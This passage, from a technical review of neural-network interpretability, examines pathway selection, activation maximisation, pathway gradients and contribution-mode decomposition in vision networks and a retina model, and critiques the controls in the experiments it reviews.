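The exact search can also be used to check the shortcut of choosing strong neurons layer by layer. In a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, a search guided by the most important neurons had to examine about 10,000 times as many chains as requested before finding all the strongest ones. A similar shortcut may have affected the results for vision transformers. Influence Pattern scores chains with nearly the same formula as Liu and colleagues, but Wang, Liu and colleagues paired it with a greedy search. It may have done poorly against the joint attribution score because of the search rather than the formula, and no experiment has yet separated the two explanations.

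In the same digit network, fewer than 0.1% of the chains accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the connections between two layers or close to 10% of the neurons in a layer. By this measure, describing the network by its chains is much sparser than describing it by its neurons, though 0.1% of more than a billion chains is still about a million.

### Active neurons with little net effect

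The digit neuron in the previous section had almost no net effect because its strong onward chains cancelled each other out. A net effect can also be small because all the chains are weak. To find out how common cancellation is, Liu and colleagues examined all 128 neurons in the first hidden layer for each combination of image class and output score.

Liu and colleagues divided each neuron's gross contribution, which ignores signs, by the size of its net contribution, so a ratio of 1 means no cancellation. The ratio was roughly three times as large when they split each neuron's contribution by complete onward chains as when they split it by direct connections to the next layer. Much of the cancellation therefore happens further downstream and can't be seen from the next layer alone. Neurons with only weak chains and neurons with strong chains that cancelled both occurred across the network.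 Networks trained from three different random starts gave nearly the same distribution, so the effect is not specific to one training run. They also found cancelling chains between attention heads in a vision transformer, and in a model of the mouse retina.

Contributions depend on the baseline, so Liu and colleagues also tried a grey image, a white image and the average of all digits in place of the black image. The original neuron's net contribution shifted somewhat, but the gross positive and negative amounts hardly changed, and the lists of strongest chains mostly overlapped by more than 80%. They also tested the scores by replacing the signal along the neuron's 100 strongest chains with its baseline value, while varying which other first-layer neurons were at their baseline values. The effects closely followed the computed contributions.

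Choosing a neuron by its net contribution therefore ignores neurons whose effects cancel, and this can change the decoded pattern. In the small network at (1, 2), $a_2$ has the largest net contribution, 4, and its pattern is "$x_2$ is large". But $b_2$ has the largest gross contribution, because its chains contribute $-2$ and 4, whose absolute values sum to 6. Its pattern is "$x_2$ exceeds $x_1$".

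## Synthesising an input that drives the pathway

The most direct way to decode a chosen pathway is to search for an input that maximises its response. Nguyen and colleagues call this search activation maximisation and credit the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others. It needs only a number to maximise and the gradient of that number with respect to the input, so the same procedure works for a single neuron, a class score or a network with most of its neurons removed.

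### Climbing the gradient

In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Activation maximisation reverses this:

1. Freeze the weights.
2. Start from an image of random noise, $x_0$.
3. Run the image through the network and record the response, $\Phi(x_t)$.
4. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, which tells how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the response.
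5. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the response.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the response reaches a chosen level or a set number of steps has passed.

With a step size $\eta$, one round is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \frac{\partial \Phi(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The search also needs a limit on the size of the input. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the response, so without a limit there is no largest response. For images, the permitted range of pixel values provides this limit. For the four-neuron network of the previous sections, we can rescale the input to length 1 after each step, so that $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$.

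Suppose the search starts at (0.6, 0.8), where $b_2$ is active, the response is $2x_2 - x_1 = 1$ and the gradient is $(-1, 2)$. A step of size 0.1 leads to (0.5, 1.0), which rescales to about (0.45, 0.89), where the response is 1.34. Further steps lead to (0, 1), where the response is 2, the highest for any input of length 1.

A search that starts at (0.8, 0.6) ends at a different point. At the start, $b_2$ is inactive, so the response is just $x_1$ and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. The search moves to (1, 0) and stops with a response of only 1, because every small move from there lowers the response. Gradient ascent finds a local peak, and the starting point determines which one. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in practice, searches from different random images often converge to similar results.

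A high response also doesn't mean the image is specific to its target. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest", an antelope. It will probably also raise the score for "impala", perhaps above the hartebeest score, because the two animals look alike.

### Why the plain version produces noise

Without further precautions, this procedure rarely produces a recognisable picture when applied to a real classifier. Nguyen and colleagues show a search for "bell pepper" in CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network labels the final image a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained static. Similarly, a search that starts from a real photograph of a school bus can produce a barely altered picture that a network labels "ostrich". Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

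One reason is the number of pixels. VGG-16 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers. If the gradient has an average size of 0.001 per number and stays constant, changing each number by 0.1 in the favourable direction would raise the response by about 15. The individual changes are small and needn't form any shape.

The network's design adds to the problem. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that one position. A strided convolution moves its window several pixels at a time, so some pixels lie under more windows than others and collect more gradient. *Feature Visualization* shows that both operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the search then copies into the image. It presents this as an important but incomplete explanation.

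An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the response:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \bigl(\Phi(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr).$$

Here $R(x)$ might be the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress noise, but also real edges, because edges are fine detail too.

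### Frequencies and random transformations

*Feature Visualization* instead changes the coordinates in which the search takes place. Any image is a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, which determines how fine its stripes are, a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where the stripes fall. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, the broad shapes. The method searches over the strengths and positions of these waves, after scaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical images. With $z$ for the adjustable numbers, $w$ for the scaling and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the operation that adds the waves up into an image,

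$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z).$$

If a wave's strength in the image is $wz$ and the response has slope $g$ with respect to that strength, the slope with respect to $z$ is $wg$. A step of $\eta w g$ in $z$ changes the wave's strength by $\eta w^2 g$. A broad wave with a weight of 10 changes 100 times as much per step as a fine wave with a weight of 1 and the same slope, so broad shapes form early and fine noise accumulates slowly.

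This technique, called preconditioning, differs from a penalty because it leaves the response at every image unchanged. The noisy images still score highly, but the search is less likely to end at one. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently points towards it. The method also separates the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs.

Random transformations work on a different principle. Before each step, the procedure shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so it looks for an image with a high average response over many versions:

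$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[\Phi(\tau(x))\bigr],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. Consider a pattern of alternating light and dark stripes, each one pixel wide. A shift by one pixel swaps light and dark, so a filter that responded positively to the stripes now gets the opposite input, and the average benefit is small. A broad shape such as the outline of a fruit hardly changes when it moves by one pixel.

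Neither technique ensures that the whole picture is coherent. Nguyen and colleagues found that images for "bell pepper" often contained several scattered pieces of pepper, because adding another patch of shiny green skin easily raises the score. Several copies of an object in a decoded image are therefore poor evidence that the network represents a group of objects.

### Deeper networks and later methods

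The 2017 recipe works well on GoogLeNet and VGG but has trouble with later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then averaged the images' frequency spectra. The images had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs, and adding more transformations did not solve the problem. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in LeNet or VGG, which matters for the pathway experiment below because it used VGG-16.

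An older way to get realistic pictures is to search only among images that a second network can produce. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator $G$ that turns a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into an image. The search adjusts $h$ instead of the pixels to maximise $\Phi(G(h))$. The results look much more like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. This is a serious drawback for decoding a pathway, because a generator trained to produce plausible objects could turn even a weak or unclear preference into a convincing picture of a fig.

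Fel and colleagues avoid a generator by fixing the magnitudes. They write each wave as $re^{i\varphi}$, set every magnitude $r$ to its average over a large set of real photographs, and let the search change only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[\Phi\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\bigr].$$

High-frequency noise can't build up, because no wave can become stronger than it is in an average photograph. The search has half as many numbers to adjust and needs only two transformations, random cropping and added noise. Fel and colleagues chose phase because experiments with human vision found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. They also average the gradients over the whole search to find the areas it changed most, then fade out the rest of the picture.

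They report that their images look more realistic than the 2017 method's and get better numerical scores. The scores deserve some caution because one of them measures similarity to real images of the class, and the method builds in a statistic of real images. The constraint also excludes some patterns. For example, the method can't produce an image made up entirely of fine, even stripes, even for a neuron that responds to exactly that pattern, because nearly all of the image's energy is at one frequency.

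*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reports recognisable results from a simpler method. Zhu and Cangelosi combined a frequency representation with random transformations, without fixing the magnitudes, and ran 1,000 steps for every image. They tested four networks, ranging from MobileNet, with about 4 million weights, to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with about 86 million. For "ladybug", all four produced red and black spots, though the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries. One of the other networks was ResNet50V2, which Fel and colleagues had counted among the failures of the older approach, so the two findings partly conflict. Both groups relied largely on visual judgement and may have set different standards for a readable image.

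Zhu and Cangelosi say that the frequency representation itself suppresses noise, but their algorithm as printed has no scaling $w$. By the calculation above, with equal weights every frequency moves in proportion to its slope, as in ordinary gradient ascent on pixels. In the printed algorithm, only the random transformations could have reduced the noise.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (2025) changes the gradient instead. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU neuron either passes the gradient on in full or blocks it, so a barely active neuron counts as much as a strongly active one. In the small network, $b_2$ is inactive at (1, 0.99) and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At (1, 1.01), $b_2$ has an activation of 0.02 and supplies about 2% of the response, but the gradient becomes $(-1, 2)$, which points towards a different pattern.

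The proposed remedy is a soft gate that reduces the influence of weakly active neurons during the backward pass only. With this gate, simple gradient ascent on pixels quickly produced readable images on several networks trained on ImageNet. The method resembles a soft version of a pathway, since it gives most weight to strongly active neurons. But the modified gradient is no longer the gradient of the response, so a readable image might partly reflect the gate.

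### Restricting the network to a pathway

Decoding a pathway uses the same search on a reduced network. The image still passes through every layer, but only the pathway's neurons react to it, and the gradient flows back only through them. The other neurons must still output something, and there are two natural choices. Let $m$ be the pathway's list of ones and zeros, $a(x)$ the activations that the current image produces and $\bar a$ the activations that the original photograph produced. The neurons then output

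$$m \odot a(x) \quad \text{(others at zero)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \odot a(x) + (1 - m) \odot \bar a \quad \text{(others frozen)}.$$

For the small network, the original input is (2, 1), at which $b_2$ is dead. The table gives the best input of length 1 in each case.

| Neurons that react | Other neurons | Response | Best input |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | none | $b_1 + b_2$ | (0, 1) |
| $\{a_1, b_1\}$ | zero | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ | (1, 0) |
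| $\{a_1, b_1\}$ | frozen | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ | (1, 0) |
| $\{a_2, b_2\}$ | zero | $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ | (0, 1) |
| $\{a_2, b_2\}$ | frozen | 2 for every input | none |

The full network's best input is a large $x_2$, but the response at (2, 1) came entirely from $x_1$. Restricting the network to $\{a_1, b_1\}$ gives the correct pattern for that response.

The pathway $\{a_2, b_2\}$ satisfied the pruning objective without carrying the response. When the other neurons are set to zero, nothing inhibits $b_2$, and the search finds a clear but irrelevant pattern. When they are frozen instead, $a_1$ stays at 2, so the sum inside $b_2$ is $2x_2 - 4$, which is negative for every input of length 1. The gradient is then zero everywhere, so the search stays at its starting point.

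As with pruning, setting neurons to zero can activate dead neurons, so the search runs on a different network from the one that processed the photograph. Freezing neurons keeps the original balance, but every frozen value acts as an extra bias derived from the photograph, so the search starts with information about the photograph.

Khakzar and colleagues freeze the neurons outside the pathway when they compute gradients for attribution maps. For decoding, they write only that they restrict the network to the pathway, which could mean freezing the outside neurons or setting them to zero. Their public code, CAMP-eXplain-AI's *PathwayGrad*, has a separate decoding script built on Lucent, a feature-visualisation package. The README describes a stored pathway as a "mask" of activations, but a mask could be used for either method, so neither the paper nor the README establishes which one decoding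 uses.

### The "fig" experiment

Khakzar and colleagues used preconditioning and random transformations to decode the "fig" photograph, which also contains a bird. They repeated the search with different parts of the network. The pathways had a sparsity of 98%, keeping one neuron in fifty.

| Part of the network | Resulting image |
|---|---|
| Entire network | Features of figs in general |
| All neurons active for the photograph | An image similar to the photograph |
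| NeuronIntGrad or NeuronMCT pathway | The figs from the photograph, without the rest |
| Distillation-guided routing, gates started at 1 | Content related to the photograph |
| Distillation-guided routing, gates started at random | Something like noise |
| Greedy pruning | Something like noise |

Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the pathways chosen by contribution encode the features behind the prediction, while most pruned pathways do not. The large difference between the images is consistent with the count of dead neurons in the previous section. The noise probably does not come from the failure that Fel and colleagues describe, since they did not see it in VGG.

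The noise is weaker evidence against the pruned pathways if Khakzar and colleagues froze the outside neurons. A pathway with many dead neurons might then pass back little gradient, as $\{a_2, b_2\}$ does in the small network, and the final image would resemble the starting noise. That image would confirm that the neurons were dead but add little to the earlier count. If the outside neurons were at zero instead, the result would be more informative, because the pruned pathway can then produce the response and the search could have found a clear pattern.

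The experiment is also small. Khakzar and colleagues judged the images by eye, and the published comparison uses one photograph. They do not report how many photographs they tried, whether they chose this one because its result was clear, or whether a search from different noise gave the same image. Ordinary searches tend to converge, which offers some reassurance, but nobody has established that they do so in a network with 98% of its neurons removed or frozen.

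### The missing random control

A more basic problem is that the experiment has no comparison with an equally small set of active neurons chosen at random, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to the contribution scores.

Khakzar and colleagues used no contribution scores to make the image from the active neurons. They only left out the dead neurons, and the result changed from figs in general to something like the particular photograph. The dead neurons already had an activation of zero, so setting them to zero was the same as freezing them. The information about the photograph must therefore have come from the list of which neurons were active, not from frozen values.

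How much information such a list can hold depends on whether a neuron is a whole channel or one position in it, which Khakzar and colleagues do not specify. With one entry per position, choosing 2% of VGG-16's 13 million entries can encode up to 1.8 million bits, more than the approximately 1.2 million in an uncompressed photograph at the network's input size. Real pathways contain less than this upper limit because the activations of neighbouring neurons are related. With one entry per channel, the limit is below 600 bits, enough to indicate what kinds of features are present but not to reproduce a picture. The resemblance to the photograph therefore suggests that the entries were positions.

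The search target is another source of figs, because every search in the experiment raised the "fig" score. The entire network produced figs without using the photograph. A random set of the photograph's active neurons might therefore also produce figs in roughly the right places, since raising the score would produce the figs and the list of active neurons would determine their positions.

The pruned pathways can't be the control because they differ from the contribution pathways in both how the method ranks neurons and how many dead neurons it includes. At 90% sparsity, most of the greedy pathway's neurons were dead, and its image resembled noise. Routing with gates initialised at 1 selected few dead neurons, and its image showed content related to the photograph. These results would look much the same if it only mattered whether the selected neurons were active.

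In the small network at (2, 1), selecting neurons by contribution score would do better than the random control. The three active neurons, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b_1$, form three pairs. Only $\{a_1, b_1\}$ gives a response when the other neurons are set to zero. Neither neuron in $\{a_1, a_2\}$ reaches the output, and in $\{a_2, b_1\}$ the neuron $b_1$ has lost its only input. Choosing a pair at random therefore recovers the pattern one time in three, while choosing by score recovers it every time. But this network has no spare neurons, and where many neurons carry overlapping signals, random sets should succeed more often and the advantage of the scores could be much smaller.

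CAMP-eXplain-AI lists "Random" among its methods for extracting pathways, so some of the code for such a comparison exists, but the published decoding images don't include a random pathway. A fair test would draw the random neurons only from those active for the photograph and match the contribution pathway's number of neurons in each layer. Otherwise a random set might fail because it had too few neurons in a narrow layer. The test would also need several random draws and more than one photograph. If the random sets produced a faint version of the whole scene, including the bird, while the contribution pathways produced only the figs, the difference would be due to the contribution scores. If both produced the figs, the image would mostly reflect the "fig" score and the list of active neurons.

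## Finding the pathway's pattern in the original input

A synthesised image shows what a pathway responds to most strongly, which may not appear in the photograph. Another way to decode a pathway is to mark the parts of the photograph that it relied on, using an attribution map that gives every pixel a score. Khakzar and colleagues compute such a map from the gradient of the response and call their method the pathway gradient.

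### Computing the pathway gradient

The method has five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record every activation.
2. Choose a pathway by contribution, with NeuronMCT or NeuronIntGrad.
3. Replace every neuron outside the pathway with a constant equal to its recorded activation.
4. Run a backward pass from the response to the pixels. The constants pass no gradient back, so it reaches the pixels only through the pathway.
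5. Use the gradient at each pixel as that pixel's score.

Let $m$ be the pathway's list of ones and zeros, and $\hat\Phi(\bar x; m)$ the response to an input $\bar x$ with the outside neurons frozen. For the photograph $x$, the map is

$$g = \left.\frac{\partial \hat\Phi(\bar x; m)}{\partial \bar x}\right|_{\bar x = x}.$$

Freezing doesn't change the network's response to the original photograph, only how the response changes when the photograph does. In a ReLU network, the ordinary gradient for a pixel is the sum of the products of the weights along every chain of active neurons from that pixel to the response. The pathway gradient includes only the chains that stay inside the pathway.

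In the four-neuron network at (2, 1), the pathway $\{a_1, b_1\}$ and the full network both have the gradient $(1, 0)$, which correctly marks $x_1$. At (1, 2), NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad both select the pathway $\{a_2, b_2\}$ at 50% sparsity. With $a_1$ and $b_1$ frozen at 1, the response is $1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 - 2)$ for positive $x_2$, so the pathway's gradient is $(0, 2)$, while the full network's is $(-1, 2)$.

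This map marks $x_2$ but leaves out $x_1$, although $b_2$ represents "$x_2$ exceeds $x_1$". The inhibition from $a_1$ remains only as a constant. A pathway gradient can therefore locate the evidence for an answer but miss an input that inhibited it.

### How far the input can move

If the gradient changes abruptly near the photograph, two photographs that look identical could get different maps. Khakzar and colleagues therefore prove that their pathways are locally linear, meaning that the response is a linear function of the input within some distance of the photograph, so the gradient there is constant.

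*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) supplies the basis for the proof. A ReLU network becomes a linear model once we fix which neurons are active, so it stays linear until the first neuron switches on or off. Let $z_j$ be the sum inside neuron $j$ before ReLU. The neuron switches where this sum reaches zero. Moving the input straight along the gradient changes the sum fastest, by $\|\nabla_x z_j\|_2$ per unit of distance, so the nearest switching point is at a distance of $|z_j| / \|\nabla_x z_j\|_2$. The radius of the linear region is the smallest of these distances:

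$$\hat\epsilon = \min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\|\nabla_x z_j\|_2}.$$

The minimum excludes neurons with zero gradient, because no small change in the input affects them. The table gives the distances for the full small network at (2, 1).

| Neuron | Sum $z$ | Gradient of $z$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| $b_1$ | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| $b_2$ | −2 | (−2, 2) | 0.71 |

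The radius is 0.71, and the nearest switching point is (1.5, 1.5), where $b_2$ is about to become active. In the pathway $\{a_1, b_1\}$, the neurons $a_2$ and $b_2$ are constants and can't switch, so the radius grows to 2.

The general case follows because freezing leaves every sum at its original value, and only the pathway's neurons can still switch. If those neurons are all active, their sums are all above zero, so the smallest distance is too. Pathways chosen by NeuronMCT or NeuronIntGrad with a positive threshold meet this condition, because a dead neuron scores zero.

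### What the proof leaves open

The proof guarantees only that the radius is above zero. This is also true of a full ReLU network at almost every input, because the radius is zero only if some neuron's sum is exactly zero. A dead neuron's sum is normally negative, so it is also some distance from its switching point.

Khakzar and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover pruned pathways, which may contain dead neurons, but these pathways are usually locally linear too. In the small network at (2, 1), the irrelevant pathway $\{a_2, b_2\}$ is linear within a radius of 1, compared with 0.71 for the full network. Its gradient is zero throughout that region, so the gradient is stable but marks no part of the input. Local linearity therefore doesn't show whether a pathway carried the response.

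Freezing a neuron can shrink the radius. Suppose two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and feed a third with weights 1 and $-1$ and a bias of 1. At $x = 3$, the two signals cancel, the third neuron's sum stays at 1, and the radius is 3. Freezing the neuron with weight $-1$ changes the sum to $x - 2$ and reduces the radius to 1.

The result's practical value depends on the size of the radius, which Khakzar and colleagues do not measure. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses simple networks with one hidden layer to show that ordinary training produces linear regions too small for useful guarantees. If each position in a channel counts as a neuron, a VGG-16 pathway at 90% sparsity still has about 1.3 million neurons, and the radius is the smallest of that many distances. The formula also ignores max pooling, which redirects the gradient when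 a different activation becomes the largest.

### Testing the maps

The case for the pathway gradient therefore rests on three experiments by Khakzar and colleagues. They used a small network, ResNet-8, on CIFAR-10, and the much larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet and Birdsnap, a collection of photographs for telling bird species apart.

One experiment removes pixels in order of their score on the map, lowest first, and records how much the original network's output changes. If the map is good, the output should hardly change until important pixels are removed.

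In this design, a picture with missing pixels is unlike any in the training data, which alone may change the output. Another experiment therefore removes the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of pixels and retrains the network on the altered images. A large drop in accuracy means that the map had found pixels with information about the class. The experiment took more than 100 training runs, so Khakzar and colleagues left out ImageNet. Because it tests a newly trained network, it shows which pixels are informative, but not whether the original network used them.

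The table summarises each curve by the area under it. Lower is better in both experiments.

| Method | Low-scoring pixels removed: CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap | ImageNet | Retrained: CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the full network | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.702 | 0.243 |
| Pixel value times gradient | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
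| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

The pathway gradient is far better than the four methods above Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues attribute this to scoring neurons instead of pixels. Removing one pixel from an object leaves it recognisable, so single pixels score low even when the object is decisive. A neuron responds to a group of related pixels, and its score covers the whole group.

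The remaining experiment checks whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. Khakzar and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after on 1,000 ImageNet images. The pathway gradient's maps changed clearly. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients on their way back, is known to give nearly the same map for a randomised network, so its maps can look convincing while explaining nothing about the network. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

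### Whether good maps validate the pathway

Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the experiments also validate the pathways, as sets of neurons that correspond to critical features of the input. The best evidence for this is the comparison with the full network's gradient, which is the pathway gradient when the pathway includes every neuron. Leaving out the neurons outside the NeuronIntGrad pathway improved the retraining score considerably, lowering it from 0.728 to 0.574 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.269 to 0.099 on Birdsnap.

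Grad-CAM weakens the inference because it scores well without selecting a critical pathway. It takes a weighted sum of the channels in the last convolutional layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Before smoothing, it slightly beat the pathway gradient on ImageNet and in the Birdsnap retraining, and was close behind elsewhere. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that smoothness helps Grad-CAM in the retraining experiment, and smoothing did improve their own maps. They did not smooth the other pixel-level methods in the same way, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap smoothing alone would close. The pathway gradient's maps are more detailed than Grad-CAM's, which helps show exactly which feature a pathway picked up.

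Like the "fig" experiment, these experiments lack a control that uses an equally large random set of active neurons. Khakzar and colleagues also didn't test maps from pruned pathways, which they considered pointless. Without either comparison, we can't tell whether the improvement over the full gradient comes from choosing the right neurons or from thinning out the gradient in general.

Even a perfect map would not identify the pathway, because different sets of neurons can give the same map. In the small network at (2, 1), $\{a_1, b_1\}$ and the full network both give $(1, 0)$. The pathways in the ResNet-50 tests also kept 30% of the neurons, while the "fig" pathway kept 2%. Khakzar and colleagues show maps at several sparsity levels, and the marked area narrows as the pathway shrinks, but they judged the maps by eye.

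### Splitting the map into parts

A pathway gradient merges everything the pathway relied on into one map. If a network recognises a violin by its wood and by the hands holding it, the map marks both but doesn't show which neurons respond to each.

In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) separate the parts by following individual pixels forward through a VGG-16 that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 83% accuracy. The image's activations determine which routes are open, and each pixel belongs to the channels where its signal is strongest. Pixels that share a channel form a part. In a picture of a car, an early layer had at least five parts, including the body and the background, while the last pooling layer had three.

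Lyu and colleagues note that the shapes are not unique, since they change if parts are not allowed to overlap. A more serious problem is that the algorithm adds 1 to every weight so that signals grow from layer to layer, which turns an inhibitory weight of $-0.2$ into an excitatory one of 0.8. The strength of a pixel's signal therefore does not measure its contribution to the channel, and the parts are weak evidence about what drove the response.

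In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead group neurons by their contributions. Their method, CODEC, looks for groups of channels that contribute together across many images, then finds the part of each image that acts through each group.

They applied integrated gradients to ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet images, with the score of the network's top answer as the response. Adding up the contributions at all positions gives one number per channel. For a layer with $d$ channels, each image thus has a list $c$ of $d$ contributions, and CODEC uses only the positive ones for the grouping. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components, then approximates every list as

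$$c \approx z_1 m_1 + z_2 m_2 + \dots + z_k m_k.$$

Each $m_i$ is a mode, a fixed set of non-negative weights over the channels. The loading $z_i$ measures how strongly the mode is present in the image, and the autoencoder sets loadings below a threshold to zero. The standard version has three times as many modes as channels. The modes explained 85% of the variance in contributions on average across layers.

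### Mapping a mode back to the image

For each pixel $x_i$, CODEC adds up the gradient that passes through the mode's leading channels and multiplies the sum by the pixel's value:

$$C_i = x_i \sum_{j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $y$ is the response, and $h_j$ runs over the activations at every position in those channels. The restriction applies to only one layer, whereas a pathway gradient requires every neuron it passes through to belong to the pathway.

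For the input (1, 2), the small network's gradient through $b_2$ is $(-2, 2)$. Multiplying it by the input gives $-2$ for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, which sum to $b_2$'s contribution of 2. The signed map shows the comparison between $x_1$ and $x_2$ that the pathway gradient lost. But for display, Melander and colleagues keep only positive values, which here would leave just $x_2$. They also filter the map and raise its contrast sevenfold before laying it over the photograph.

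The main example uses two modes from the seventh layer that correlate strongly with the class "violin". Across four images from different classes, each mode picked out a recurring feature, such as shiny wood or hands. So the pattern behind a group of neurons that correlates with "violin" can be a component that violins share with other things, or something that often appears beside them, rather than the violin itself.

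This is more specific than one map for the whole prediction, but the evidence is visual and covers few images. To save computation, Melander and colleagues also made the displayed maps with a different rule from the one they used to find the modes. They show mathematically how to split the integrated contributions exactly among the pixels when accuracy matters more.

### Testing the modes

The evidence is stronger for the modes than for the maps. As a control, Melander and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on activations. It reconstructed its data about equally well, explaining 84% of the variance, but its modes correlated less with the classes, especially in the middle layers.

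They then switched off the leading channels of the mode most correlated with each class, and measured accuracy on that class and on another chosen at random. They could eliminate a class by switching off fewer channels with contribution modes than with activation modes. Removing 2% of the channels, taken from the two modes most correlated with "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they instead kept only the leading channels, the network recognised black widows and little else.

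The removal test is the more convincing of the two, because a network reduced to the channels that favour "black widow" might give that answer for every image. It would then score well on black widows and badly on all other classes. Ruling this out requires the false acceptance rate, which Yu and colleagues measured for their reduced network. The test images also came from the 50,000 used to find the modes, which could inflate the results for both kinds of mode but shouldn't favour contributions over activations.

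Changing the random seed or most other settings made little difference, provided there were more modes than channels. However, the comparison between seeds used the sum of all the modes that correlated with a class, so it shows that the total for "violin" is stable, but not that every run separates wood from hands in the same way.

In a vision transformer, contribution modes again worked better than activation modes for removing a class, but both worked less well than in ResNet-50. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since removing an entire feed-forward layer from one block lowers performance by only about 10%. In the later blocks, switching off the units in activation modes sometimes harmed other classes more than the intended one. Units that are highly active for a class can evidently work against it, so it would be wrong to decode them as evidence for the class.

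### Receptive fields in a model of the retina

Neuroscientists similarly study which pattern of light makes a cell in the eye fire, and they call this pattern the cell's receptive field. In a network that predicts a cell's firing rate, the gradient of that rate with respect to the current image gives the receptive field at that moment. The full network's gradient for a photograph is calculated the same way.

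Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to such a model, with eight channels in each of its first two layers. A single mode contributed similar receptive fields to different cells. When several modes drove a cell, its receptive field depended on the combination, ranging from a centre with an opposing surround to oriented or textured patterns. So the cell has no single pattern that holds for all inputs.

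CODEC treats each layer separately, whereas Liu and colleagues used path contribution to follow the signal through both hidden layers of a larger model, fitted to 36 ganglion cells (the retina's output cells) from a mouse. The model's input is a 30-frame window of a natural film, and each hidden layer has 16 channels representing cell types. A path pairs one channel from each layer, so every ganglion cell has 256 paths. Each path has its own filter, and the filters add up to the cell's receptive field, accumulated from the film's average image to the current frames. This accumulated field closely matches the ordinary gradient, with a median cosine similarity of 0.98 across the cells.

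For one cell at a peak in its firing, the filters of just three paths added up to a pattern that correlated at 0.95 with the full receptive field. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single path approximates the field, but the correlation they report is for three paths combined. Correlation compares only the patterns' shapes, so the three paths need not supply 95% of the field's strength.

Liu and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that account for most of the variation, to look for paths that act together over time. The leading combination for this cell, in which 15 paths were prominent, reproduced the receptive field with a cosine similarity of 0.96. The similarity was the same with a grey screen as the baseline and in a second model trained from a different random start, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

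The cell is simpler than most of the others, though. Its paths' gross contribution was about 3 times the net output, compared with a median of 6.2 times for all 36 cells, so less of its activity cancelled out. Its four leading combinations accounted for 88% of the variation, compared with a median of 82%. Three paths may not be enough for a cell with more cancellation.

These fields are also properties of the model, so they describe the real cells only as well as the model fits them. For the example cell, the predicted firing rate had a correlation of 0.57 with the recorded rate. Across all 36 cells, the median correlation between the predicted rate and the average of ten recordings was 0.42, though noise in the recordings accounts for part of the gap from a perfect correlation.

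A comparison with known cell types offers some independent support. Some ganglion cells fire when light increases and others when it decreases. The leading combinations were more similar between cells of the same type (0.35 on average) than between cells of different types (0.18). But Liu and colleagues included only the 35 cells whose type, based on the model's receptive field, matched a separate measurement. Since the paths build that receptive field, some similarity within each type was to be expected.

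## What the most influential neuron responds to

In the "fig" experiment, the pathways that Khakzar and colleagues chose by contribution decoded to figs. They then decoded the most influential neuron in each pathway, using three steps:

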